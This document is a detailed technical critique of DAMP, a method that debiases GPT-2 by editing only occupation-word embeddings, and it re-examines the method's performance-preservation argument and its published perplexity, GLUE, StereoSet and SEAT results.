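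| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.118 → 0.051 | 12.5 → 12.6 | 25.6 → 26.7 |

GAP is a collection of Wikipedia passages with ambiguous pronouns. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and average scores on GLUE stayed the same. The training added small adjustments to the attention and feedforward layers, which DAMP leaves frozen. Changing these layers therefore need not harm performance much, at least when the changes are small and the target is narrow.

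The finding of no bias by the equal standard is somewhat suspect. A model that split every profession 50–50 would score about 0.18 against the real-world target for a job with 10% women, close to what the Llama models scored on male-dominated jobs. The method therefore found almost no difference between nurses and mechanics. That may be partly because it scores whole sentences, such as "she works as a nurse". If the score is an average over all the words, as is common, one gendered word has little effect on it. A sevenfold preference for "she" in an eight-token sentence would shrink to a ratio of about 1.3, or a split of 56 to 44.

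## Why editing only the embeddings might leave performance intact

DAMP's formula cannot separate the total direct effect from the total effect, so the case for unharmed performance rests on freezing the transformer layers. Liu and colleagues never set out that case in one place, but their preprint contains these steps:

1. A model's gender bias is the sum of a part that comes from the embeddings (the TDE) and a part that comes from the layers (the NIE).
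2. One can remove the first part by editing the embeddings while K stays frozen.
3. The model's general ability is in K.
4. The ability therefore survives the edit. Earlier debiasing methods did harm because they reduced the total effect (TE), which let K change.

The first premise is an algebraic identity, and the second is safe to assume. The conclusion depends on the third, which Liu and colleagues only assert. They assume it when they label K "pre-trained knowledge" in their causal diagram. They write that correcting the embeddings avoids a loss of performance "according to the literature", and later that the literature "has confirmed" this, but they cite no work either time.

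Their account of the earlier methods fits only one of the three they tested, a fine-tuning method that retrains the whole model with a gender-equalising loss. SentenceDebias and INLP subtract directions from the model's representations without retraining any layer, yet INLP raised perplexity in all four GPT-2 sizes. If subtracting a direction counts as changing the layers' computation, then the explanation is no longer about whether the numbers in K changed.

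Liu and colleagues also give a second explanation, which seems to conflict with the first. They compare DAMP with an older method that forces occupation embeddings to be perpendicular to a gender direction, and say that this can destroy other information in the embeddings and so hurt performance. The older method changes only embeddings, so if they are right, freezing K is not enough to preserve performance, and the kind of edit matters as well.

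### Texts without an edited word

There is a better argument for DAMP than the one in the preprint, and it starts with texts that contain none of the edited words. Let e₁, …, e_n be the embeddings of the tokens in a text, and let F_K be everything the layers do to them. The final list of numbers at the last position is

h = F_K(e₁, …, e_n),

and the score of a candidate next word v is h · u_v, where u_v is that word's row in the output matrix. If "nurse" isn't in the text, editing its embedding changes none of e₁, …, e_n. K is frozen, so h stays the same. If the output matrix also stays the same, so does every score and every probability. This would be true even if someone replaced the embedding of "nurse" with random numbers.

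In a text that contains the word, the guarantee still covers every prediction made before the model reads it, because GPT-2 attends only to the current and earlier positions. If "nurse" is the hundredth token, every prediction up to and including that of "nurse" itself is unchanged.

GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, according to *GPT-2*, Hugging Face's documentation for the library that Liu and colleagues used. If the edited words made up one token in 10,000 and occurred at random, about 95% of the predictions in a full window would come before the first edited word. If they made up one token in 1,000, about 63% would. Occupation words tend to cluster in the same texts, so more of the other texts would be untouched.

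Editing the layers offers no such guarantee, because the same layers process every text. If editing a word's embedding adds 0.1 bits of error to each prediction after that word, and those are 5% of all predictions, the average error rises by only 0.005 bits per token and perplexity by about 0.35%.

### Small edits near a minimum

For the remaining predictions, the argument depends on the size of the edit. Let L be the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity), θ the parameters and δ a change to them. A Taylor expansion gives

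L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each parameter, and the Hessian H measures how sharply the loss curves. Training pushes the loss towards a minimum, where g is zero. There, an edit δ raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, so halving the edit quarters the increase. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) uses the same approximation to estimate how much compression damages a language model.

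The pronoun share is not at a minimum, so it responds to first order:

share(θ + δ) ≈ share(θ) + c · δ,

where c is the gradient of the share. Halving the edit therefore keeps about half of the bias reduction for a quarter of the cost.

The pronoun predictions themselves show the pattern. Suppose "he" makes up 80% of the pronouns in some context, and the model has learned this correctly. If an edit moves the model's share from s = 0.8 to q, the average extra error at each pronoun is

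s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q)).

| New share | Fraction of the way to 0.5 | Extra error per pronoun (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1/6 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 1/3 | 0.037 |
| 0.65 | 1/2 | 0.078 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.278 |

Going halfway to equality costs 28% as much as going all the way.

*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of methods for removing parameters, lists the conditions for the approximation: a well-trained model with a negligible gradient, a small change, and a Hessian that stays constant along the change. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) warns that the first-order term may not vanish in practice. Training also minimizes the loss on the training text, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a different loss. Its gradient need not be zero at the same parameters, so a small edit could raise or lower the perplexity to first order.

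It is unclear whether DAMP's edits are small, because the limit on their length is about 0.017 or 0.37, depending on which of the preprint's two versions of the loss Liu and colleagues used. The second-order effect on performance grows with the square of an edit's length, so an edit at the larger limit would have about 500 times the effect of one in the same direction at the smaller limit.

Liu and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that word representations occupy a narrow cone. They cite Ethayarajh (2019), *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which found that representations crowd together most in GPT-2's last layer and much less in the input embeddings. The cone is therefore a poor reason to keep an input embedding near its old value, and the second-order loss in performance from moving it is a better reason.

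### The same argument applies to the layers

The expansion applies to any parameters, not only embeddings, since δ can be a change to any of them. A small edit to K near a minimum therefore also raises the loss only slightly. Shrestha and Srinivasan's results are consistent with this, since their small adjustments to the layers of two Llama models hardly affected knowledge scores.

In this approximation, freezing K can make debiasing reduce performance more. Let a be the change to one embedding parameter and b the change to one layer parameter. Suppose each moves the pronoun share by 0.1 per unit, and together they reduce performance by 0.01(a² + b²) bits. To move the share by 0.3 with the embedding alone, a must be 3, which reduces performance by 0.09 bits. Setting both to 1.5 moves the share by the same amount but reduces performance by only 0.045 bits. More generally, for a given change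 in the share, the least harmful edit to the whole model never reduces performance more than the least harmful edit to the embeddings, because an edit to the whole model may leave K unchanged.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, the older compression technique on which *SVD-Surgeon* builds, deletes some parameters and then adjusts the rest to compensate. DAMP freezes the layers, which prevents this kind of compensation.

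Freezing every parameter except the embeddings has a practical advantage, because an optimiser looks for the least damaging edit only if its objective measures damage. A debiasing loss on pronouns doesn't measure grammar or knowledge of geography, so an optimiser that can change 117 million parameters may damage either without increasing the loss. Editing one embedding in the smallest GPT-2 changes only 768 numbers, which gives the optimiser far fewer ways to damage the model. However, adding a penalty for damage on ordinary text could also protect a model, without freezing any parameters.

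The effect of an edit depends on its direction as well as its size. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to all the weights of models with seven or eight billion parameters. Scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed nearly constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B at a noise level of 0.01, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions left the safety score unchanged. But even a short step in the worst direction they could find destroyed every ability they tested.

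DAMP's edits fall between random changes and deliberately harmful ones, as did further training in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Further training behaved much like random noise when the new data resembled the old, but did damage sooner when the data differed.

These results may not carry over to GPT-2. The flat regions grew with model size, and the performance of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters declined smoothly instead. GPT-2 small and medium have even fewer parameters. The flatness also appeared mainly in tests that mark each generated answer right or wrong. Measures based on probabilities changed smoothly, so perplexity can change even when the score on such a test does not.

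### Frozen layers with new inputs

The third premise, that general ability is in K, is flawed because unchanged parameters do not guarantee unchanged behaviour. A frozen layer's output still depends on its input. When "nurse" has a new embedding, later positions may attend to it more or less and receive different information from it. The same embedding is used in "The nurse said that" and "The nurse gave him an injection of", so an edit that balances the pronoun predictions after the first can change the predictions after the second.

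de Vries and Nissim (2020), in *As Good as New*, took this to an extreme. They froze the layers of an English GPT-2 and trained only new embeddings, for Italian or for Dutch. The small model reached a perplexity of 44.2 on Italian and 48.9 on Dutch. It wrote many correct sentences, with occasional lapses such as English word order in Dutch. Every parameter in the layers was the same as before, yet the model now wrote another language.

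The experiment gives the premise some support. The English layers evidently contain much that is useful for other languages, and de Vries and Nissim froze them so that training with random embeddings would not erase it. But they concluded that the embeddings carry grammatical information as well as meaning. Editing an occupation word's embedding could therefore affect how the model handles that word's grammar.

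They also tried converting the small model's new embeddings for use in the medium GPT-2. Of the four methods they compared, one that only rotates and reflects the embeddings preserved the largest share of each word's 1,000 nearest English neighbours, 61% on average. But its perplexity was about 8 trillion on Italian and 5 trillion on Dutch. A least-squares conversion preserved slightly fewer neighbours (56%) and had far lower perplexity, 364 on Italian and 294 on Dutch.

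This weakens Liu and colleagues' second explanation, that DAMP preserves performance because it retains the arrangement of the embeddings. Embeddings can keep much of their arrangement and still be useless to the layers that take them as input. DAMP's edits are far smaller than a conversion between models, so we shouldn't expect them to do as much damage.

Other work shows how much a model can learn when only its embeddings are trained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the randomly initialized layers of small transformers and trained only the input embeddings and the output matrix. With 1,024 numbers per token, these models scored 100% on each of four tasks, including ten-digit addition and finding a value in a long sequence. Models trained this way on children's stories could also write grammatical but mostly nonsensical text.

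Zhong and Andreas explain that random layers already contain many possible computations and that the trained embeddings steer the input to the useful ones, so the ability depends on the embeddings and layers fitting together. Models with random layers were much worse at memorising arbitrary pairings, recalling 4.5% compared with 80.5% for fully trained models. The random models had fewer trainable parameters, but they also stored less per trainable parameter (0.41 bits compared with 2.88). The premise is therefore roughly right for stored facts but doesn't hold in general.

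### The closest test of the premise

Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested nearly the same idea as DAMP before Liu and colleagues released their preprint. They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention professions and added a copy of each with the genders swapped, 6.1 GB of text in all. They trained RoBERTa, a blank-filling model, on this text in two ways. The first updated every parameter, while the second, called GEEP, froze the whole model and learned only new embeddings for the professions.

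| | Original | GEEP (new embeddings only) | All parameters updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average (eight tasks) | 86.5 | 83.3 | 80.2 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 64.1 | 50.5 | 38.9 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 78.4 | 68.7 | 60.2 |
| Winogender (accuracy) | 50.9 | 64.5 | 57.3 |

Freezing the model roughly halved the drop in GLUE score, from 6.3 points to 3.2, and gave higher accuracy on Winogender, which suggests less reliance on stereotypes. Both versions were trained on the same text, so this is decent evidence that freezing helps, though it did not prevent the drop entirely. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting "cannot be fully avoided" because GEEP discards the old profession embeddings and learns the new ones from less text.

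CoLA and RTE account for about 90% of GEEP's total loss, while four other tasks stayed within 0.1 points of their original scores. By the exact-invariance argument, the frozen RoBERTa should process a sentence without a profession exactly as before. The drop of almost 14 points on CoLA, a grammar test, must therefore come from sentences that mention professions, from the extra training that GLUE involves, or from chance. The published scores have no error margins. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that tasks with more of their own training data depend less on what a model learned earlier.

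GEEP starts its new embeddings from random numbers, whereas DAMP starts from the old ones and penalises any movement away from them. GEEP's drops in performance are therefore evidence against the claim that freezing K is enough to preserve performance, but not against the claim that small edits to the embeddings do little harm to performance.

### One matrix with two jobs

Exact invariance also requires an unchanged output matrix, but GPT-2 normally uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output. Hugging Face's documentation describes the output layer's weights as "tied to the input embeddings", and the library shares the two by default. Liu and colleagues never mention separating them, and their algorithm sets the result "as the embedding of w" in the model. If they kept the default, DAMP also changed how readily GPT-2 produces each occupation word in every text.

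When "nurse" isn't in the text, h is unchanged, but the score of "nurse" as the next word goes from h · e to

h · (e + δ) = h · e + h · δ.

Let a = h · δ be this shift, and let p be the old probability of "nurse". The softmax then divides the probability of every other word by

1 + p(eᵃ − 1),

where the e in eᵃ is the usual constant, 2.718. If a and p were the same in every context, perplexity on text without the word would rise by this factor. For p = 1 in 100,000, the rise would be:

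| Shift in score (a) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% |
| 5 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 12 | 163% |

A large positive shift can make the model put "nurse" into texts that have nothing to do with nurses. A negative shift is much less dangerous, because it mainly lowers the probability of a word that is already rare.

The shift cannot exceed the length of h times the length of the edit. If the 768 numbers in h had a typical size of 1 (an assumption for illustration), the length of h would be about 27.7. An edit of length 0.017 would then shift the score by less than 0.5, which would be harmless. An edit of length 0.37 could shift it by up to about 10, which could do visible damage if the edit pointed the same way as h. The effects of editing many words add up.

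DAMP's loss does not directly measure this side effect. The pronoun share depends only on the difference between the scores of "he" and "she", so the score of "nurse" cancels out. Only the distance penalty limits the side effect, and it penalises changes of the same size equally, whatever their direction.

Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, showed that adding a few embedding rows can ruin a model's output. He added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the vocabulary of the small GPT-2, with small random embeddings, and asked it to continue a sentence about why dogs are great. The model produced nothing but "Aragorn" and "Frodo", though neither name was in the prompt. The scores of the existing words were often large and negative, so new words with scores near zero took almost all of the probability. The large GPT-2 did not have this problem.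 Hewitt added untrained rows rather than making small edits to existing ones, but such edits can also affect the output by changing the words' scores.

The similarity of a model's final-layer vectors across a text may also matter. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su and Collier, 2022) measured this similarity and found an average cosine of 0.75 or more in the small and medium GPT-2 models, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors varied much more in direction in the large and extra-large GPT-2 models and in every other model tested. When the vectors all point roughly the same way, editing a word's embedding shifts that word's score by a similar amount in every context, so a harmful shift would be harmful almost everywhere.

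This might explain why DAMP doubled the medium model's perplexity but barely changed that of the two larger models. Nobody has tested this conjecture, and the small model is evidence against it, because it has the same geometry but its perplexity rose by only about 4%. Repeating the experiment with the original output matrix would show whether the conjecture is right.

The two jobs also pull a shared embedding in different directions during training. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, found that a shared matrix develops more like an output matrix than an input one. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, confirmed this by comparing a version of OLMo-1B that has a shared matrix with one that has separate matrices. After they aligned the matrices, the shared one had an average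 similarity of 0.719 to the separate output matrix and 0.525 to the separate input matrix. They traced the difference to early training, when gradients from the output side were much larger. What Liu and colleagues treat as a word's input representation may therefore mostly reflect the contexts the word tends to appear in.

A simple fix would be to keep the old rows for output and use the edited ones only for input. For the 169 professions of Vig and colleagues, this would add about 130,000 parameters to the smallest GPT-2, an increase of 0.1%. It would restore exact invariance without changing the pronoun shares that DAMP optimises. Many newer models wouldn't need the fix because they already have separate input and output matrices. Lopardo and colleagues list Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models among these, while the smaller Qwen3 models still use one matrix for both.

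### The cost of even odds

Giving pronouns equal odds worsens a model's fit to text that uses them unevenly, whichever parameters are edited. Where "he" makes up 80% of the pronouns, for example, it adds 0.278 bits of loss per pronoun. Freezing K cannot prevent this, because the loss depends on the model's predictions, not on how it makes them. The claim that removing bias from the embeddings causes no degradation is therefore false, taken literally, for any text with uneven pronouns.

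The added loss is tiny, though. If such a pronoun occurs once in 10,000 tokens, the added loss averages 0.000028 bits per token, which would raise the small GPT-2's perplexity from 25.17 to 25.1705. It is even smaller if the imbalance is greater in the model's predictions than in the text. If the model's share is 0.9 and the text's is 0.8, lowering the model's share to 0.8 improves the fit, which worsens only if the share falls further.

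Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 26.28 for the small model after debiasing, an increase of about 0.062 bits per token. Making the pronoun odds even adds 0.278 bits per affected pronoun, so it could explain the whole increase only if more than one token in five were such a pronoun. These pronouns are much rarer than that, so nearly all of the increase must have another cause, such as the changed output scores or lost information about the occupations themselves.

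## What the GPT-2 experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested DAMP on all four sizes of GPT-2 and compared it with three other debiasing methods. INLP and SentenceDebias remove gender directions from the model's representations. The third, GEL, retrains the whole model with a gender-equalising loss. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and ran GLUE, two gender versions of SEAT, and the StereoSet items that involve both gender and occupation. They did not run GLUE on the extra-large model, which was too big for their hardware.

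DAMP's perplexity and GLUE scores are the same in the 2022 preprint and the 2023 revision, although they describe different ways of writing templates. The 2022 algorithm keeps texts that reach 15 words without passing the pronoun threshold, while the revised one discards them and starts again. The templates are random samples, so a new run would almost certainly have changed the scores slightly. It is therefore unclear which procedure produced the reported scores.

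### Perplexity

| Model | Unedited | DAMP | INLP | SentenceDebias | GEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.17 | 26.28 | 6.7 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Medium | 18.46 | 36.92 | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 157.6 | 2.1 × 10³² |
| Large | 16.44 | 16.53 | 21.05 | 16.47 | 17.13 |
| Extra-large | 14.79 | 14.96 | 17.68 | 15.21 | 15.45 |

DAMP raised perplexity by 4.4% in the small model, 0.5% in the large one and 1.2% in the extra-large one. It doubled perplexity in the medium model, adding one bit of loss per token. The edited medium model predicts text worse than the unedited small model, which has a third as many parameters.

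Liu and colleagues don't mention the doubling. They correctly note that DAMP had the lowest perplexity of the four methods on the medium model, but the other three scored 158 or far worse. The 2022 version had no column for the unedited model, so its readers could not see the change. In the revision, they added the column but still concluded that the method has little impact on performance.

GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at once, so the researchers had to split the text to measure perplexity. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a tutorial for the Hugging Face library they used, recommends a sliding window, in which successive chunks overlap and each prediction has more context. A copy of the tutorial on CoCalc, a site that hosts programming notebooks, gives a perplexity of 19.44 for the large GPT-2 without overlap and 16.44 when the window moves 512 tokens at a time. The second figure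 matches the table's score for the unedited large model, which indicates that the researchers used the same sliding window.

An older version of the script, still visible in a copy from Hugging Face, gives 16.53 for the same unedited model, which is also DAMP's score. The increase on the large model is therefore no bigger than the effect of changing scripts. The two columns could even come from different versions of the script, since the unedited scores appeared only in the revision. SentenceDebias's score is a reason to doubt this. It was already in the 2022 table, so the older script would have scored the debiased model better (16.47) than the original (16.53).

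A change of script could not explain the doubling on the medium model. A rough calculation narrows down the possible causes. With a window that moves 512 tokens at a time, nearly every prediction has between 512 and 1,023 earlier tokens in view. If the edited tokens make up one in 10,000 and occur at random, about 7% of predictions would have one in view. If all the damage were in those predictions, each would need about 13.5 additional bits of error to raise the average by one bit, which is a doubling of perplexity. The unedited medium model averages 4.2 bits per token, so the affected predictions would average about 17.7 bits, which is worse than the 15.6 bits from guessing blindly among all 50,257 tokens.

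If one in 1,000 tokens is an edited token, about 53% of predictions are exposed, and an extra 1.9 bits on each of them would be enough to account for the damage. This suggests that either the edited tokens are quite common or the damage also reached text without them.

Both explanations are possible, because some edited tokens are common word endings and the edited embeddings may also have served as output rows. But all four models have the same vocabulary, so the word endings don't explain why only the medium model got so much worse. The run may also have gone wrong, and repeating it with new templates would be an easy way to check.

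### Baselines that stopped working

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257. On the small model, all three competing methods produced perplexities far above that. To reach 10¹⁶, a model must repeatedly give almost all its probability to wrong tokens.

INLP and SentenceDebias do not normally do this to GPT-2. When Meade and colleagues applied them to the same small model, perplexity rose from 30.2 to 42.5 with INLP and 65.5 with SentenceDebias. These increases are large, but the models still worked. INLP trains a series of gender classifiers, and Meade and colleagues used only 10 for GPT-2, compared with 80 for other models, because they found that using more made it unstable. Liu and colleagues don't say how many they used. Their note on the source of the baseline code gives the same repository twice, so it isn't clear where the code for each method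 came from.

The comparisons on the small and medium models therefore provide almost no evidence that freezing the layers protects a model. The only partial exception is SentenceDebias on the medium model, where the perplexity of 157.6 is bad but not absurd. On the two larger models, which offer a fairer test, GEL raised perplexity by 4.2% and 4.5%, and INLP raised it by 28% and 20%. DAMP did better than GEL by about 0.05 bits per token on both.

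SentenceDebias raised perplexity by only 0.2% on the large model, less than DAMP did, and by 2.9% on the extra-large model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the smaller increase on the large model but say that SentenceDebias was much less effective than DAMP at reducing bias. Their StereoSet results do not support a claim that strong, given the number of test items.

### GLUE

The averages without WNLI in this table are calculated from the published task scores.

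| | Unedited | INLP | SentenceDebias | GEL | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, all nine tasks | 73.01 | 73.06 | 72.63 | 70.65 | 73.13 |
| Small, without WNLI | 76.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 75.1 | 77.2 |
| Medium, all nine tasks | 76.93 | 75.39 | 76.76 | 76.01 | 76.78 |
| Medium, without WNLI | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| Large, all nine tasks | 78.46 | 78.18 | 77.85 | 76.47 | 78.71 |
| Large, without WNLI | 82.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.1 |

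DAMP has the best average score across all nine tasks of the four debiasing methods at every model size, and it beats the unedited model at two sizes. These differences are tiny, though, and the comparison has several problems.

Three of the rows for the small model reuse earlier results. The scores for the unedited model, INLP and SentenceDebias match those in Meade and colleagues' survey to the last digit on all nine tasks. INLP's 73.06 therefore almost certainly comes from their working model, which had a perplexity of 42.5, and not from the ruined one in the perplexity table. DAMP's lead of 0.12 points over the unedited model is also a difference between two research groups' results. In the survey, a small GPT-2 retrained on gender-swapped text scored 74.21, a point above DAMP, even though retraining changes every layer.

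Meade and colleagues did not test the medium model, so those rows are presumably new. These results show that GLUE can miss severe damage. The medium model's perplexity was above 10¹⁵ after INLP and above 10³² after GEL, yet its GLUE average fell by only 1.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. Unless Liu and colleagues ran the two tests on different versions of these models, the additional training for GLUE repaired nearly all the damage. DAMP's stable GLUE score on the medium model is therefore poor evidence that the doubling of perplexity did no harm.

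WNLI has a large influence on the ranking. In this task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another when the answer depends on what a pronoun refers to. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) reports 71 items in the WNLI development set, which researchers normally use for such comparisons. One item changes the WNLI score by 1.4 points and the nine-task average by 0.16 points, which is more than DAMP's lead on the small model.

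WNLI is a yes-or-no task, but every model in the comparison scored below 50%, so the scores are very weak evidence of ability. On the medium model, INLP's score fell from 35 correct answers to 20, which lowered its overall average by 2.3 points. Without WNLI, INLP and SentenceDebias both score higher than DAMP on the medium and large models. INLP on the medium model also scores 0.9 points higher than the unedited version, despite its much worse perplexity.

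The unedited medium model's score on QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, also looks like a copying error. It is 87.71, exactly the small model's score, but the medium model scores between 90.5 and 90.8 after INLP, SentenceDebias or DAMP is applied. If the true score were about 90.7, the unedited model's average would be 77.3, and DAMP's loss would grow from 0.15 points to about 0.5.

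Even without these problems, GLUE would be a weak test of DAMP, because only about 11% of its development items contain an occupation word, according to Kaneko and colleagues. The share ranges from 8% in QQP, a set of question pairs, to 34% in RTE. Any harm DAMP did to the words it edits would therefore have little effect on the average score.

Kaneko and colleagues measured this dilution in BERT using three debiasing methods, one of which targets occupation words, as DAMP does. After debiasing with that method, BERT did slightly worse relative to the original on items with occupation words than on the full set in all nine tasks. On MNLI, the largest of the tasks that test whether one statement follows from another, it lost 0.32 points on those items and 0.05 overall. The differences are small, and some of the figures are puzzling. Only six WNLI items contain an occupation word, so one answer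 changes the score on them by 16.7 points, yet the reported loss is 1.61. Either the figures are averages over many runs or something is wrong with them.

If DAMP damaged the meaning of occupation words, RTE should show it most clearly. DAMP's RTE score rose by 0.2 points on the small model, but fell by 1.0 on the medium one and 0.4 on the large one. The biggest change is about three of 277 items. There is no sign of serious damage, but Liu and colleagues would have to score the occupation items separately to rule out a moderate loss.

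### StereoSet

DAMP minimises its own estimate of the total direct effect (TDE), but none of the published tables gives the TDE before and after the edit. It would have been easy to report, and measuring it on new templates would have shown whether the correction carries over to sentences the optimiser hadn't used. The evidence that DAMP reduces bias comes from StereoSet and SEAT instead.

On StereoSet, DAMP does not change the language modelling score (lms) at any model size. The stereotype score (ss), which is ideally 50, moves from 55.77 to 49.02 in the small model, 53.66 to 46.34 in the medium one, 52.08 to 50 in the large one and 55.10 to 51.02 in the extra-large one. This looks like a clear success in every model except the medium one.

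But the test was very small. Most of the lms values are multiples of 1/57, which suggests that there were 57 items. The stereotype scores also fit whole numbers of answers if Liu and colleagues computed them only from the items on which the model preferred a meaningful option. Working backwards from the percentages gives these counts:

| Model | Meaningful answers (of 57) | Stereotyped, unedited | Stereotyped, DAMP | icat, unedited | icat, DAMP |
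|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 51 | 28 | 25 | 80.70 | 87.72 |
| Medium | 41 | 22 | 19 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| Large | 48 | 25 | 24 | 80.70 | 84.21 |
| Extra-large | 49 | 27 | 25 | 77.19 | 84.21 |

(For the unedited small model, the printed ss of 55.77 doesn't fit 51 answers. The count of 28 comes from its icat score, which implies an ss of 54.90.)

The improvements therefore amount to three, three, one and two answers. The unedited models also showed little bias on this test. They were at most 2.5 answers away from an even split, and a model with no preference would be at least that far away more than half the time by chance. The unedited small model did show bias on StereoSet's full set of gender items, where Meade and colleagues found a stereotype score of 62.65, so testing DAMP on the full set would have been more informative.

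In the medium model, DAMP changed a slight preference for stereotypes, 3.66 points above 50, into an equally slight preference against them, 3.66 points below. The icat score stayed at 66.67, the same score as SentenceDebias, so Liu and colleagues are mistaken in writing that DAMP's icat score beat the baseline at every model size.

For the same reason, the unchanged lms is weak evidence that performance was preserved. The medium model gave 41 meaningful answers both before and after an edit that doubled its perplexity, so the 57 items were too few, or too easy, to detect the damage. The unedited medium model also scored 71.93 on this measure while the small one scored 89.47, which is odd because the medium model is clearly better at predicting text.

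Some baseline scores raise further doubts. SentenceDebias has the same three scores on the small and medium models, and GEL has the same three on the large and extra-large ones. Identical results are possible with so few items, but GEL also has a SEAT score of 0.8263 on both of its models, and an exact match to four decimals is very unlikely. Three other results, from INLP on the small model and GEL on the medium and small ones, fit tests with 61, 81 and 99 items instead of 57. Perplexity was severely degraded in all three cases.

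### SEAT

Liu and colleagues report results on two versions of SEAT, SEAT-6 and SEAT-6b. They say that DAMP came first in three of the eight comparisons: both tests on the small model and SEAT-6b on the medium one. Their table has no row for the unedited model, so it doesn't show whether DAMP changed the scores.

For the small model, Meade and colleagues provide the missing baseline, with effect sizes of 0.138 and 0.003 before any debiasing. DAMP's are 0.1377 and 0.0029, which round to the same values. DAMP therefore had the best results in these two comparisons because it left the measured association almost unchanged, while the other methods increased it.

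This match is expected because DAMP edits only occupation words, so a SEAT sentence without an edited token keeps exactly the same representation. The output matrix doesn't affect the scores because SEAT ignores the model's predictions. The match is modest evidence that DAMP doesn't change how the model represents such sentences, but it also means that SEAT can hardly detect DAMP's effect on bias.

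On the larger models, the SEAT-6 scores are much higher:

| Model and test | INLP | SentenceDebias | GEL | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, SEAT-6 | −0.17 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Medium, SEAT-6b | 0.82 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Large, SEAT-6 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Large, SEAT-6b | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Extra-large, SEAT-6 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Extra-large, SEAT-6b | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.30 |

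If DAMP leaves these sentences alone too, its scores are those of the unedited models. The large and extra-large GPT-2 would then have strong gender associations on SEAT-6, with effect sizes above 1. Only GEL has noticeably lower scores on these two models, though the duplicated 0.8263 makes its figures hard to trust.

### The reply about indirect effects

Where DAMP reduces bias less than its competitors, Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a large natural indirect effect (NIE). But they did not measure the NIE separately. They infer that it is large from DAMP's smaller reduction in bias, so the explanation would fit any result.

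Testing the explanation would require first estimating the NIE, for example with neutral words in the same templates, and then checking whether DAMP does worst where the estimate is highest.

The explanation also fits the results poorly. DAMP's clearest losses are to GEL on SEAT, which doesn't measure pronoun predictions, so the NIE as the paper defines it isn't part of the score. A simpler explanation is that the SEAT sentences contain few of the words that DAMP edits. On StereoSet, DAMP was further from 50 than all three competitors only on the medium model, where it overshot and scored below 50. A large remaining NIE in the same direction as the original bias would have left the score above 50.

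They add that DAMP always has the best combined score even in such cases. The medium model is again an exception, because DAMP only ties with SentenceDebias there.

### Plots of the edited embeddings

Liu and colleagues also examined the embeddings directly. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to construct a two-dimensional "gender subspace". They then plotted selected occupation words in this plane before debiasing, after an older method that removes the gender component, and after DAMP. In the DAMP plot, words with male and female associations are closer together but roughly keep their original arrangement. They conclude from this plot that DAMP preserves performance by retaining the arrangement of the embeddings.

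The plot cannot support that conclusion because it shows only two of the 768 or more dimensions of each embedding, the two that carry the most gender information. Other information about nurses or mechanics is mostly in the dimensions the plot omits. An edit could preserve the plotted pattern and disrupt the other dimensions, or do the reverse.

Gonen and Goldberg had criticised earlier methods for removing the gender component of a word but leaving it surrounded by the same stereotyped neighbours. Liu and colleagues checked for this in a second plot, which shows how many of each occupation's nearest words were male-associated. Before debiasing, the count rose along an S-shaped curve with the occupation's original bias. Afterwards the points lay near a horizontal line, so the original bias no longer predicted an occupation's neighbours.

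This is their most interesting result on bias, because DAMP's loss contains nothing about neighbours. If the result holds, correcting the pronoun predictions also rearranged the embeddings in a sensible way. But they give no numbers, such as a correlation before and after, and don't say which model the plot shows.

The flat line is also hard to reconcile with the idea that DAMP's edits are tiny. With the loss as printed in the algorithm, an edit could lower the total loss only if it were shorter than about 0.03, even for an occupation with the most lopsided pronoun shares possible. An edit that short would probably not change many of a word's neighbours, so the flat line suggests much longer edits, closer to what the other version of the loss allows. Longer edits would make the medium model's drop in performance less surprising. Reporting how far each embedding moved would settle the question.

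### Comparisons still to be made

The revision's abstract states that fine-tuning only the embeddings reduces bias about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and preserves performance better. A simple test would be to train the whole model with DAMP's loss on DAMP's templates and compare it with the version that trains only the embeddings, but Liu and colleagues did not run it. GEL trains the whole model, but with a different loss and different text, so its higher perplexity could come from any of these differences.

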